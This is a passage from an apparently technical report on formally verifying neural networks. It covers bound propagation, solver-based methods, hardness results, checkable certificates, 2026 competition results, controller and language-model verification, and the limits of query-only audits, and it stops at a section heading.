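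As with the slopes, any β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and gradient steps find a good one. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these bounds is sound and complete for ReLU networks. They also proved that, with the best α and β and fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the method reaches the same bound as an exact solver for the straight-line version of the problem. If the method also improves the limits on the hidden neurons, it can reach a tighter bound than that solver.

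#### Many cheap cases or a few expensive ones

This approach is faster because it relies on matrix multiplications, which graphics processors can run for many cases at once. Earlier verifiers called an exact solver in every case, and those solvers do not run well on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues compared their method with an older, exact-solver method on 100 properties of a small image network, with a limit of one hour per property. The older method examined about 1,000 cases per property, took 2,368 seconds on average and ran out of time on 36 percent of the properties. Their method examined about 208,000 cases per property, took 118 seconds on average and ran out of time on 3 percent.

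The verifier's speed also depends on which neuron it splits. A simple rule estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the largest estimate. A more careful rule tries the best few candidates before choosing. On the same 100 properties, the careful rule reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000 and almost halved the time.

How much branching adds to plain CROWN depends on the network. For one network that reads handwritten digits, CROWN alone proved robustness on 1 percent of 200 test pictures, while adding branching and β raised this to 70.5 percent. Another 23.5 percent were known not to be robust, because the network misclassified the original picture or an attack changed its answer, so at most 6 percent remained undecided. For a larger network, a ResNet trained on small colour pictures, CROWN proved robustness on 24.1 percent and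 branching raised this only to 24.8 percent. It could not have proved more, because attacks had already ruled out the rest.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these parts. According to Kaulen and colleagues, by 2025 it also had cutting planes (further constraints that tighten the bounds), a way to split neurons that are not ReLUs, and a procedure that discards portions of a case that are already known to be safe. Its developers reported that this procedure more than halved both the size of some problems and the time to solve them.

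### Handing the problem to a solver

The older approach is to write the question as a list of constraints and use a general solver to search for a counterexample. If the solver shows that the constraints have no solution, the property is proved. For the claim that y is always above 0.6, the list would contain the limits on x₁ and x₂, the network's equations, and the negated claim, y ≤ 0.6. Every weight appears in the list as a coefficient, so this approach needs the same numbers as bound propagation.

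Without the ReLUs, all the constraints would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, could solve them quickly. The simplex method starts with some assignment of values and repeatedly corrects variables that are outside their limits. *Reluplex*, short for "ReLU with simplex", extends this procedure. It gives each neuron two variables, one for the ReLU's input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the value the ReLU would produce.

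In the example, the search might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 0. To bring y down to 0.6, it sets the first neuron's output to 0.9. The linear equations now hold, but the neuron's input is still 0, for which a ReLU would output 0. The search therefore raises x₁ to 0.9, which raises the neuron's input to 0.9. The second neuron then receives −0.9 and outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, so the search has found a counterexample, (0.9, 0), without splitting on any neuron.

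For the true property, y > 0, the solver looks for y ≤ 0, but its repairs keep conflicting. It then splits on a neuron, assuming first that the neuron is active and then that it is inactive, and finds a contradiction in both cases. In the worst case, the solver must check 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons for a network with n ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, but *Reluplex* reports that the search could ignore many of them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images.

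Tjeng and colleagues used a different kind of solver, for mixed-integer programs. These are problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable ReLU with input v and output r becomes

r ≥ v, r ≥ 0, r ≤ v − l(1 − a), r ≤ u·a, where a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the first and third constraints force r = v. If a = 0, the second and fourth force r = 0. The four constraints thus describe the ReLU exactly. The straight-line relaxation differs from this exact encoding only in letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then combine into r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), which is CROWN's upper line.

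Stable neurons need no switch, so tight limits l and u make the problem smaller. Tjeng and colleagues first compute quick interval limits, then compute tighter ones only for neurons that are still unstable. On a network that reads handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture. When they computed the limits for all possible pictures instead of only those in the situation, the average rose to 58 seconds. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a counterexample for 4.38 percent of the test pictures and a proof for every other one.

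Some verifiers now combine the two approaches. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes limits by bound propagation and then passes a mixed-integer program to a commercial solver. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, manages its splits with techniques from logic solvers and uses bounds to rule out cases.

### Why no method is fast on every network

All of these complete methods can take exponential time, and there is strong reason to think this is unavoidable. *Reluplex* reports that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Encoding a logic puzzle as a network shows the difficulty.

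The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "p or q or not r" fails only if p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, so a single neuron can detect the failure:

ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true

The network has one such neuron for each clause, and the network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' results. So y₁ is 1 if every clause is true and 0 or less otherwise.

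A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and p = q = r = 0.5 would pass this test without solving the puzzle. To exclude such inputs, a second output, y₂, sums ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables. Each term is zero when its variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The property is now that no input gives both y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, which is true exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

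A verifier that was complete and always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. Nobody has found a way to do that, and most computer scientists believe there is none. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks of this kind, with one hidden layer and between 2 and 100 variables. Half of its 100 formulas have a solution.

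NP-completeness leaves open whether networks with few inputs or few layers are easier. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, examined this question. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it is a linear formula. The example has two, x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂. One complete method is to go through all the regions and solve a linear problem in each. With d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n neurons, counting the output layer, there can be on the order of

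n^((ℓ−1)·d)

regions. For an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five inputs, this comes to about 10⁵¹. It is a great deal less than the 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons, but still far too many to go through.

Froese and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs even if the number of layers is fixed, and with the number of layers even if the number of inputs is fixed. Even a network with a single input can be hard to verify if it is deep enough. Settling for an approximate answer does not help, since it is NP-hard to find the network's maximum to within any constant factor.

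These statements are about the worst networks that anyone could construct, so a particular trained network may not be hard to verify. Reluplex, for example, proved property 3 on 42 real networks. But the statements do mean that a developer can't promise in advance that a complete verifier will finish, and that a better algorithm won't remove the problem for good.

### Who checks the verifier

Wang and colleagues' soundness theorem covers the method but not the code that implements it, so a sign error in step 2 of the backward pass would be enough to produce false proofs.

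One safeguard is to test a verifier on problems with known answers. Kaulen and colleagues describe two benchmarks for this purpose. Every property in SoundnessBench has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof of one almost certainly has a bug. SAT ReLU includes both true and false properties, so it can also expose a verifier that wrongly reports violations. A verifier could still pass both benchmarks and give a wrong answer about the network someone needs to verify.

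#### Certificates

A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier record why a property holds, in a form that a much simpler program can check. Bound propagation suits this because checking lines is much easier than finding good ones. In the example, the record would contain the limits −1 and 1 and the line (v + 1)/2 for each neuron. The checking program would confirm that the limits follow from the inputs, that the line is never below the ReLU between those limits, and that the sum comes to 0.5. To check the line, it only has to compare it with the ReLU at the two limits, because the ReLU's graph between them never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints.

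If the verifier split the problem, the record must also include the list of splits and the values of α and β for each case. The checking program confirms that no case is missing and recomputes one bound per case. It doesn't need the gradient steps, the rules for choosing neurons or the abandoned attempts, which make up most of a verifier's code. A badly chosen α or β makes the bound too low and the check fail, but it can't make a false property pass. Zhong and colleagues divide the work in the same way for their cryptographic proofs. Their program searches for suitable lines in the ordinary way, and the part that has to be trusted checks each pair of lines with four inequalities.

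Such a certificate can be far larger than the network, because a proof may need hundreds of thousands of cases, each with its own settings for many neurons. A refutation needs only one input. α,β-CROWN also rounds its calculations to 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, so a bound that it finds to be slightly above zero may fall below zero when the checking program calculates it exactly. The verifier would then have to find a bound further above zero.

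#### Proving the program correct

Programmers can also prove that the checking program never accepts a false bound. They do this with a proof assistant, software that accepts a mathematical argument about code only if every step follows. A checking program with such a proof is called a formally verified certifier.

Proving that a program is correct is much easier for a small program than for a full verifier. α,β-CROWN depends on the machine-learning library PyTorch, on the CUDA software for graphics processors and, for some benchmarks, on a commercial solver. A proof of its correctness would have to cover all of these or assume they are correct. A certifier simple enough to verify in full will usually have to use simpler bounds, and so return "unknown" more often, or check certificates produced by a faster, unverified program. Even then, the proof covers only what its authors stated. If they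 described the arithmetic as exact but the computer rounds, the guarantee doesn't account for rounding errors.

With a certificate, an outside checker doesn't have to trust the developer's verifier but still needs the weights. The checking program has to multiply out the same layers as the verifier did, and without the weights it can't check whether the certificate belongs to the network. Only cryptographic methods such as Zhong and colleagues' remove the need to hand over the weights.

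## How large a network can be checked

Researchers can't tell from the worst-case results how large a network a verifier can handle in practice, so they test verifiers on actual networks. At the competition in July 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 properties on the main track, or 94 percent. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 1,982 of them and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters (weights), and α,β-CROWN settled all the properties for that network. It did much worse on some networks with only 70,000 parameters.

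### How the competition works

Researchers and companies propose the benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of related properties with their networks and a time limit for each property. The rules say the limits within one benchmark should add up to at most six hours, so networks that are slow to check come with few properties. The largest network has 18 properties, with an average limit of 20 minutes each. The organisers run every tool themselves, using common file formats and rented cloud machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the kind with a graphics processor.

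On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get proportionally fewer, so a benchmark with 12 properties counts as much as one with 1,080. A wrong answer cancels the points from 15 right ones. In 2026, NeuralSAT scored zero on safeNLP even though it correctly settled 963 of the 1,080 sentence boxes, because another 86 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

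Benchmarks that at least half the teams vote for form the regular track, and the rest form the extended track. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 round, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. α,β-CROWN won that round too, settling 2,575 properties, of which it proved 1,493. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 settled. The rise from 2,575 to 3,164 in 2026 doesn't measure progress, because the regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24. The organisers have suggested keeping some benchmarks for comparing years.

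The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 properties and received no penalties on the regular track. If people can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, certificates that a simple program can check become more valuable, since fewer people will have read the verifier's code.

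### Why the number of parameters misleads

These are α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 2026 benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Situation | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | a ring-shaped region of flight states | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of distance, angle and speed | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | both inputs between −2 and 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
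| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ResNet for small photos | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to every pixel value | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The lattice networks show that parameter count can be a poor measure of a network's complexity. Each one combines a set of linear formulas in two inputs, and even the largest has only 64. Most verifiers cannot read the networks' natural form, which has many parallel paths, so the maker merged the paths into an ordinary layered network. This produced tens of millions of parameters, many of them zero.

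The number of inputs is a better guide to whether a network can be checked. α,β-CROWN settled 390 of 391 properties on the six regular benchmarks whose networks all have at most six inputs. It failed to settle 209 properties on the whole regular track, and 206 of those concern networks that take images. Splitting each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges into ten gives 100,000 boxes, which a graphics processor can work through quickly. For an image with 3,072 inputs, halving each range gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

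Methods for checking the ACAS Xu networks have also improved. In 2017, Reluplex took from seconds to days per property and did not finish some of them. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, taking at most 116 seconds on each.

Most verifiers can fail to prove anything about a network even when it has few inputs and parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about a quadrotor controller with 275 parameters. Two other verifiers found some counterexamples.

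### The size of the situation

The image classifier VGG16 has 150,528 inputs, far more than any other network on the regular track, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, so all the other inputs are constants and the set of inputs to check has very few dimensions.

The size of the situation determines how many neurons are unstable. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and gets 1 for the original picture. If one pixel can change by up to 0.1, the sum changes by at most 0.005, so the neuron stays active and the verifier never has to split it. If all 784 pixels can change by that much, the sum can change by up to 3.92, and the neuron may switch off. A small enough situation leaves almost every ReLU stable, so the network is close to a linear formula, however many weights it has.

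Many of the successful proofs about image networks cover only a very small range of inputs. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a network with up to 7.4 million parameters has to recognise an object while the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much less than it would on a robot driving past the object.

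Few proofs cover situations in which many inputs can vary. The benchmark with the most inputs, 1.2 million, came from the aerospace company Collins and was on the extended track. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties, so it provides no evidence about proofs at that size.

### Network type and training

The vision transformers in the table have fewer parameters than most of the other image networks, but they are harder to check. The central operation of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is attention, which computes a weighted average whose weights also depend on the input. To find these weights, the network multiplies pairs of numbers that both vary with the input, then applies exponentials and a division. A verifier can enclose a ReLU between two lines in one variable, but it must bound a product in two variables at once, and the looseness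 of the bounds builds up over the layers.

Developers of α,β-CROWN built this benchmark using simplified networks. The networks have only two or three layers, with three attention units each. The usual normalisation step divides by a number computed from the current input, but these networks use a version whose numbers are fixed after training. They label about 60 percent of their test pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties in up to 100 seconds each.

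Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. They may be correct, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because its makers had removed nearly every property with a known counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200, and the makers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

Binarised networks are hard to check for a different reason. Their weights, and often the values passed between layers, can only be −1 or +1, which saves memory and power in a car. The function that produces these values jumps from −1 to +1, so straight-line bounds on it are loose near the jump. The function is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero there and can't guide a search for counterexamples. No tool proved any of the 45 properties tested on three binarised networks that read traffic signs, but α,β-CROWN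 refuted 36 of them, so at most nine could have been true.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to check. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable while every output stays the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 properties in a benchmark built this way. PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94, although it had settled all the original ACAS Xu properties.

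Developers can also train a network to be easy to check. During training, they compute interval bounds on the scores for each picture and its neighbourhood, and adjust the weights to improve the worst case as well as the ordinary result. This tends to reduce accuracy. For two networks trained this way to resist changes of 8/255, α,β-CROWN failed to reach a verdict on only 1.3 percent of test pictures, but the networks label just 57 percent of the pictures correctly. Ordinary training reaches well over 90 percent on the same data.

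A larger network may be more robust without anyone being able to prove it. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a narrower and a wider network, both trained to resist changes of 2/255. α,β-CROWN proved the narrower one robust on 66.0 percent of test pictures and ran out of time on 6.6 percent, so the true share is between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. It proved the wider one robust on 60.3 percent and ran out of time on 14.3 percent, so the true share is between 60.3 and 74.6 percent, and either network could be the more robust.

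### How the choice of problems affects the success rate

The 94 percent at the top of this section depends on which problems people chose. Almost a third of the properties are safeNLP's boxes around sentences, which are checked on tiny networks, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without them, its rate falls to 91 percent.

Many benchmark makers remove easy problems. For the image benchmarks CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they first ran plain CROWN and removed every picture for which it found a proof. They kept some properties with counterexamples, about 18 percent for CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools. α,β-CROWN settled 80 percent of the remaining CIFAR-100 properties, and would have settled a larger share of an unfiltered sample. For a power grid benchmark, the makers chose the size of the situation so that a simple attack would not find a counterexample.

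The effect is easiest to see in the benchmark built from the six networks trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had settled 95 percent of the original 60,000 properties. The benchmark's maker then picked 60 of them based on how long they had taken, including 18 that had timed out after 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 63 percent of these 60 on the same networks, with an average time limit of six minutes.

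Other choices make the problems easier. Participants vote for the benchmarks, and a team has little reason to vote for one that its tool can't read. Benchmark makers also simplify networks until verifiers can process them. In the object-detection benchmark, for example, they replaced the main part of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network and shrank the images to 52 by 52 pixels. Seven of the 24 regular benchmarks came from the α,β-CROWN team, sometimes with partners, and these may suit the team's own methods.

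SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, tries a standard attack and then computes bounds once, with adjusted slopes but no splitting. It settled 1,551 properties, or 46 percent, although it also received 14 penalties. Almost half of the competition's properties therefore need no branch and bound.

A verifier's success rate doesn't measure whether the networks are safe, because a refutation counts as much as a proof. α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP property, proving 418 and refuting 662. So for most of the sentences, the classifier misclassifies at least part of the surrounding box, even though its makers trained it on those boxes.

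### Networks that steer a physical system

A controller makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the inputs to the next. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a separate yearly competition for such closed loops. In 2026, four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in the previous year. The tools all ran on the same hardware, but the organisers do not rank them.

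In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration ten times a second. A car 79 to 100 metres ahead suddenly slows down. The tool must prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays larger than 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. It passes the set of possible positions and speeds through the network to find the possible acceleration commands, then uses the equations of motion to compute where the cars could be a tenth of a second later, and repeats both steps until it has done them 50 times.

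Because each step starts from the bounds of the previous one, small errors can grow quickly. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around zero. A square of possible states stays the same size as it rotates, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is 1.41 times as wide. If a tool draws a new box after every step, its box is 32 times too wide after ten steps. The tools in the competition therefore use more flexible descriptions. For instance, CORA uses sets with curved boundaries, and CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's straight lines for the network with polynomials for the physics.

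A system is even harder to check when it includes people's choices. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, tells a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, each with three inputs and 100 hidden neurons, and the previous advice determines which network computes the next. If the advice is "clear of conflict", the pilot in the benchmark may accelerate upwards, downwards or not at all. A tool that followed each of these choices separately would have 59,049 paths to check after ten seconds. The proofs about ACAS Xu avoid this problem because they cover only the advice at a single moment.

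Most of the controllers that Sasaki and colleagues describe have about a hundred neurons or fewer, and one has a single layer of 500. The starting conditions are also narrow. The 500-neuron controller steers a simplified car on a course about ten units long, and the car's starting position can vary by only 0.05 in each direction. One of the four tools, immrax, cannot represent a controller that acts at intervals, so it treats the controller as reacting continuously and solves a slightly different problem from the others.

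A proof about the next five seconds leaves open what happens in the sixth. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, describe control barrier functions, which can cover all later times. In a simple version, someone finds a set S of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe ones. Let f be the controller and g the rule that gives the next state from the current state and the command. The property is

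for all x in S: g(x, f(x)) lies in S

If this holds, the system can never leave S. The property concerns only one step, so an ordinary verifier can check it if g is written as part of the network. The quadrotor benchmark uses a related idea, with a small network in place of the equations of flight, to prove that the craft settles at its target. Finding a suitable S or a similar certificate is the difficult part, and Fink and colleagues note that this is still an open research problem for large networks. The proof also relies on g describing the machine accurately.

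### Language models

None of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition involves a model that writes text. The closest are safeNLP's classifiers, with about 4,000 parameters, and the vision transformers, with about 70,000. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many as those transformers. Earlier research on text also focused on classifiers, most often of film reviews. The developers of NeuralSAT published a paper in 2026 on a method called ZonoGPT, but its title describes it only as a step "towards" verifying large GPT models.

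The number of possible inputs is also a problem. A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a proof about so many texts requires a compact description of them, such as a pattern that a simple machine can recognise.

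An October 2026 proposal is to convert the transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. Each token moves the machine from state to state with certain weights. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing automata and checking their properties, but nothing comparable exists for transformers.

The conversion has two steps. The first is exact and turns attention into a network that reads one token at a time. Write aᵢ for how well token i matches what the last token is looking for, and vᵢ for the information that token i contributes. Attention computes the average of the vᵢ, weighted by e^aᵢ. The new network keeps two running quantities, the logarithm of the total weight so far, g, and the average so far, f:

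gᵢ = log(e^gᵢ₋₁ + e^aᵢ)

fᵢ = fᵢ₋₁·e^(gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ) + vᵢ·e^(aᵢ − gᵢ)

After the last token, f is the result of attention. (The published version then mistakenly divides by the total weight a second time, but this doesn't affect the idea.) Each aᵢ depends on the last token, so the calculation has to start again whenever a token is added to the text.

The second step is an approximation. It fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to some maximum length, then compresses the table into an automaton with a chosen number of states. The table is a manageable size for two-letter alphabets, but with 50,000 tokens it would have about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries even if beginnings and endings were limited to two tokens each.

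The construction also covers only a single layer of attention, whereas language models stack dozens of layers with other operations in between. Because the automaton approximates the transformer, a property of the automaton carries over to the transformer only if someone can bound the difference between them. Agarwal and colleagues add a test that uses samples of a model's output to judge, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the model is close to a given automaton, but such a test could miss a rare output. Their work offers a possible route to proofs about language models, but they have not yet proved anything about a model that people use.

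### Case studies and products in service

Some of the best-known examples come from aviation. The ACAS Xu networks began as an experiment, while the Collins networks, which predict how long an aircraft part will last, are closer to a product. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 properties of the Collins networks, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. Collins presents these networks as a realistic example for future avionics, and says certification authorities will demand strong evidence before they approve machine learning in safety-critical functions.

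Fink and colleagues write that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is studying neural networks for control tasks such as steering particle beams, aligning components of the Large Hadron Collider and estimating parameters of radiation monitors. Researchers have taken first steps towards verifying the radiation-monitor network, and a study of the alignment network's robustness is under way.

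The most complete example at CERN is a network that regulates a cooling tower by imitating a slower, conventional controller. Researchers checked, among other properties, whether the network can ever command a fan speed within a given range. They used a verifier to try to prove that the speed is outside the range for every input. A counterexample is the desired result here, because it is an input for which the network chooses a speed in the range.

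These are all case studies, and none is a certified product whose approval depends on a proof about its neural network. Such a product may exist, since companies can use verifiers internally without publishing that work.

Standards are part of the obstacle in industry. IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for industrial processes such as chemical production, does not consider neural networks for the systems that have to prevent accidents, so it has no provision for using a proof about one. Fink and colleagues list newer documents that address machine learning, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, and report that these recommend formal verification for high-risk systems. At CERN, control engineers still need a specialist to translate a safety requirement into a property that a verifier can read, and tools that would let them do this alone are a future goal.

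## Why queries alone cannot usually prove that a decision never occurs

Every verifier in the competitions receives the network file, with all the weights in it. Many outside checkers have only query access, and this is usually not enough to prove that a network never makes a given decision. The argument has three premises:

1. The situation contains too many inputs to try them all.
2. Whichever inputs the checker tries, the answers fit a network that obeys the property, and they also fit another network that violates it at an untried input.
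3. Only knowledge of how the network is built could rule out the violating network, and the answers don't provide that knowledge.

The same argument applies to "always" claims. Queries can still refute either kind of claim, since one counterexample is enough. They can sometimes prove one too, if the situation contains few enough inputs to query them all or if the checker knows something about the network beyond its answers.

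### Hiding a violation between the queries

Take the one-neuron network f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) again, and the claim that its output is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. A checker queries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the answers range from 1 to 3. Someone could now add three neurons to the network whose combined contribution is

s(x) = 100·(ReLU(x − 0.94) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.95) + ReLU(x − 0.96))

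The function s is 0 everywhere except between 0.94 and 0.96, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. The enlarged network, f + s, gives the same outputs as f for all eleven queries, but its output at 0.95 is 3.9.

With more queries, the spike would only have to be narrower. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help either. As long as both networks give the same answers, the checker chooses the same next query for both, so a spike that avoids all of those queries goes undetected.

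A spike is just as easy to build in a network with many inputs. Around any point c, the function

ReLU(1 − k·(|x₁ − c₁| + … + |x_p − c_p|))

is 1 at c and 0 a short distance away, and a larger k makes it narrower. Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels takes 1,569 extra neurons.

Trained networks can change their decisions over very short distances even when nobody has planted a spike. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show a traffic-sign network whose answer switches from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight" after a slight change to the picture. Even if such spikes are rare, a proof has to exclude unlikely violations too.

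### When the checker can try every input

If a network has few enough possible inputs, trying them all can prove that a decision never occurs. A network that decides from the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible inputs, and a checker making a thousand queries per second could try them all in about 12 days. With 60 questions, it would take about 37 million years.

The size of the network hardly matters in such cases, so this kind of proof is possible even for language models, which are far too large for ordinary verifiers. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, checked five models with a few billion parameters each on three simple tasks. In one task, the model must cross a frozen lake, a 4-by-4 grid with four holes in the ice. It moves in the direction it chooses only a third of the time and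 otherwise slips sideways.

The program describes the current square in a prompt and asks the model for a one-word move, such as "LEFT". It notes every square that move could lead to, asks about each of those, and continues until it finds no new squares. This produces a complete map of what can happen when this model chooses the moves. Storm, a program for analysing such maps, uses it to compute the exact probability of ever falling into the water.

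For four of the models, this probability was between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a small network trained on the task by trial and error. The fifth model, Mistral, never falls in, but it never reaches the goal either, because its map has only four states and even the shortest route passes through seven squares. In another task, three of the five models were certain to run their taxi out of fuel.

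The maps had between 4 and 691 states. Even so, one model needed more than four hours for the 17-state frozen lake and exceeded the five-hour limit on a share-trading task. The method also requires the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues ensured this by running the models on their own computer with fixed random seeds. Someone who queries a company's service would have to trust that its answers are equally consistent.

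The results hold only for the exact wording of the prompt, and only if each decision depends on the current state alone. If the prompt included the last ten positions, there could be up to 17¹⁰, or about two trillion, different prompts for the frozen lake.

### When the checker knows how fast the output can change

A checker who knows something about the network's structure may need very few queries. Suppose the checker knows that the one-neuron network's output never changes by more than twice the change in x. Then one query, at x = 0, is enough. The output there is 1, so the output at any x up to 1 is at most 1 + 2·1 = 3, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

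The number 2 is a Lipschitz constant of this network. In general, L is a Lipschitz constant of f if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · (the largest change in any single input)

for all x and x′ in the situation. A smaller L allows stronger conclusions. If the checker knew only that L = 3 is valid, no finite number of queries could prove that the output stays at or below 3, because a function with that L could always rise slightly higher just before x = 1. The eleven queries from 0 to 1 would still prove that it stays at or below 3.05.

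#### Grids of queries

Wu and colleagues use this idea to check image networks. They lay a grid over the neighbourhood of a picture, spacing the values of each pixel τ apart, so every picture in the neighbourhood is within τ/2 of a grid point in every pixel. If the winning label has score constant L₁ and a rival has score constant L₂, the winner's lead over that rival can shrink by at most (L₁ + L₂)·τ/2 between a grid point and the pictures around it. If the winner leads every rival by at least this amount at every grid point, no rival can overtake it anywhere in the neighbourhood.

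This requires queries that return scores. If the network's owner reveals only the winning label, a checker can't see how large the lead is.

It also requires a great many grid points. Even with only two values per pixel, a picture of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ of them. Wu and colleagues therefore treat the search as a game instead of trying every point. One player picks a part of the picture, and the other changes pixels within it. Their program uses search methods like those in board-game programs to gradually tighten upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest misclassified picture.

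#### How the number of queries grows

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, worked out how hard it is to find a violation by querying at random. Suppose the situation is a cube with p inputs and sides of length δ, and the property is that the output never exceeds 0. Suppose also that the output reaches at least ε at some point. Because it can't fall faster than L allows, it is still above 0 at every input that differs from this point by less than ε/L in each coordinate. These inputs form a smaller cube with sides of length 2ε/L, so a random query finds a violation with probability

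(2ε / Lδ)^p

For L = 10 and ε = δ = 1 this is 0.2^p, which leads to the following figures:

| Number of inputs, p | Chance that one random query finds the violation | Random queries for a 95% chance of finding it | Grid queries for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00032 | 9,400 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 29 million | 9.8 million |
| 30 | 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| 784 | 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ | 3 × 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁵⁴⁸ |

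The last column assumes that the checker divides the cube into smaller cubes with sides of 0.2 and queries the centre of each. If every answer is 0 or less, the output can't exceed 1 anywhere. A laptop could do this in seconds for a network with five inputs, such as those in ACAS Xu, but it is impossible with 784 inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no strategy for choosing queries can do much better in the worst case, even if it adapts to earlier answers and every answer includes the network's gradient. Their proof divides the cube in the same way. A checker with n queries can test points in at most n of the smaller cubes, and a violation may be in one of the others.

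The formula applies only if the highest point of the violation is at least ε/L away from the faces of the large cube. If that point is in a corner, most of the smaller cube lies outside the situation and the probability is 2^p times lower. For five inputs, that means 0.00001 instead of 0.00032, and about 300,000 random queries instead of 9,400. The formula describes the narrowest violation that L allows, so a broader one is easier to hit. Violations lower than ε can be harder to find than the formula predicts.

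When few inputs matter, an audit can require a manageable number of queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a network that reads X-rays and may be relying on a watermark in the image. If the watermark covers ten pixels and L is 1, roughly 20,000 queries give about a 90 percent chance of detecting that a 5 percent change in those pixels can move the output by 1 percent.

#### Where the constant comes from

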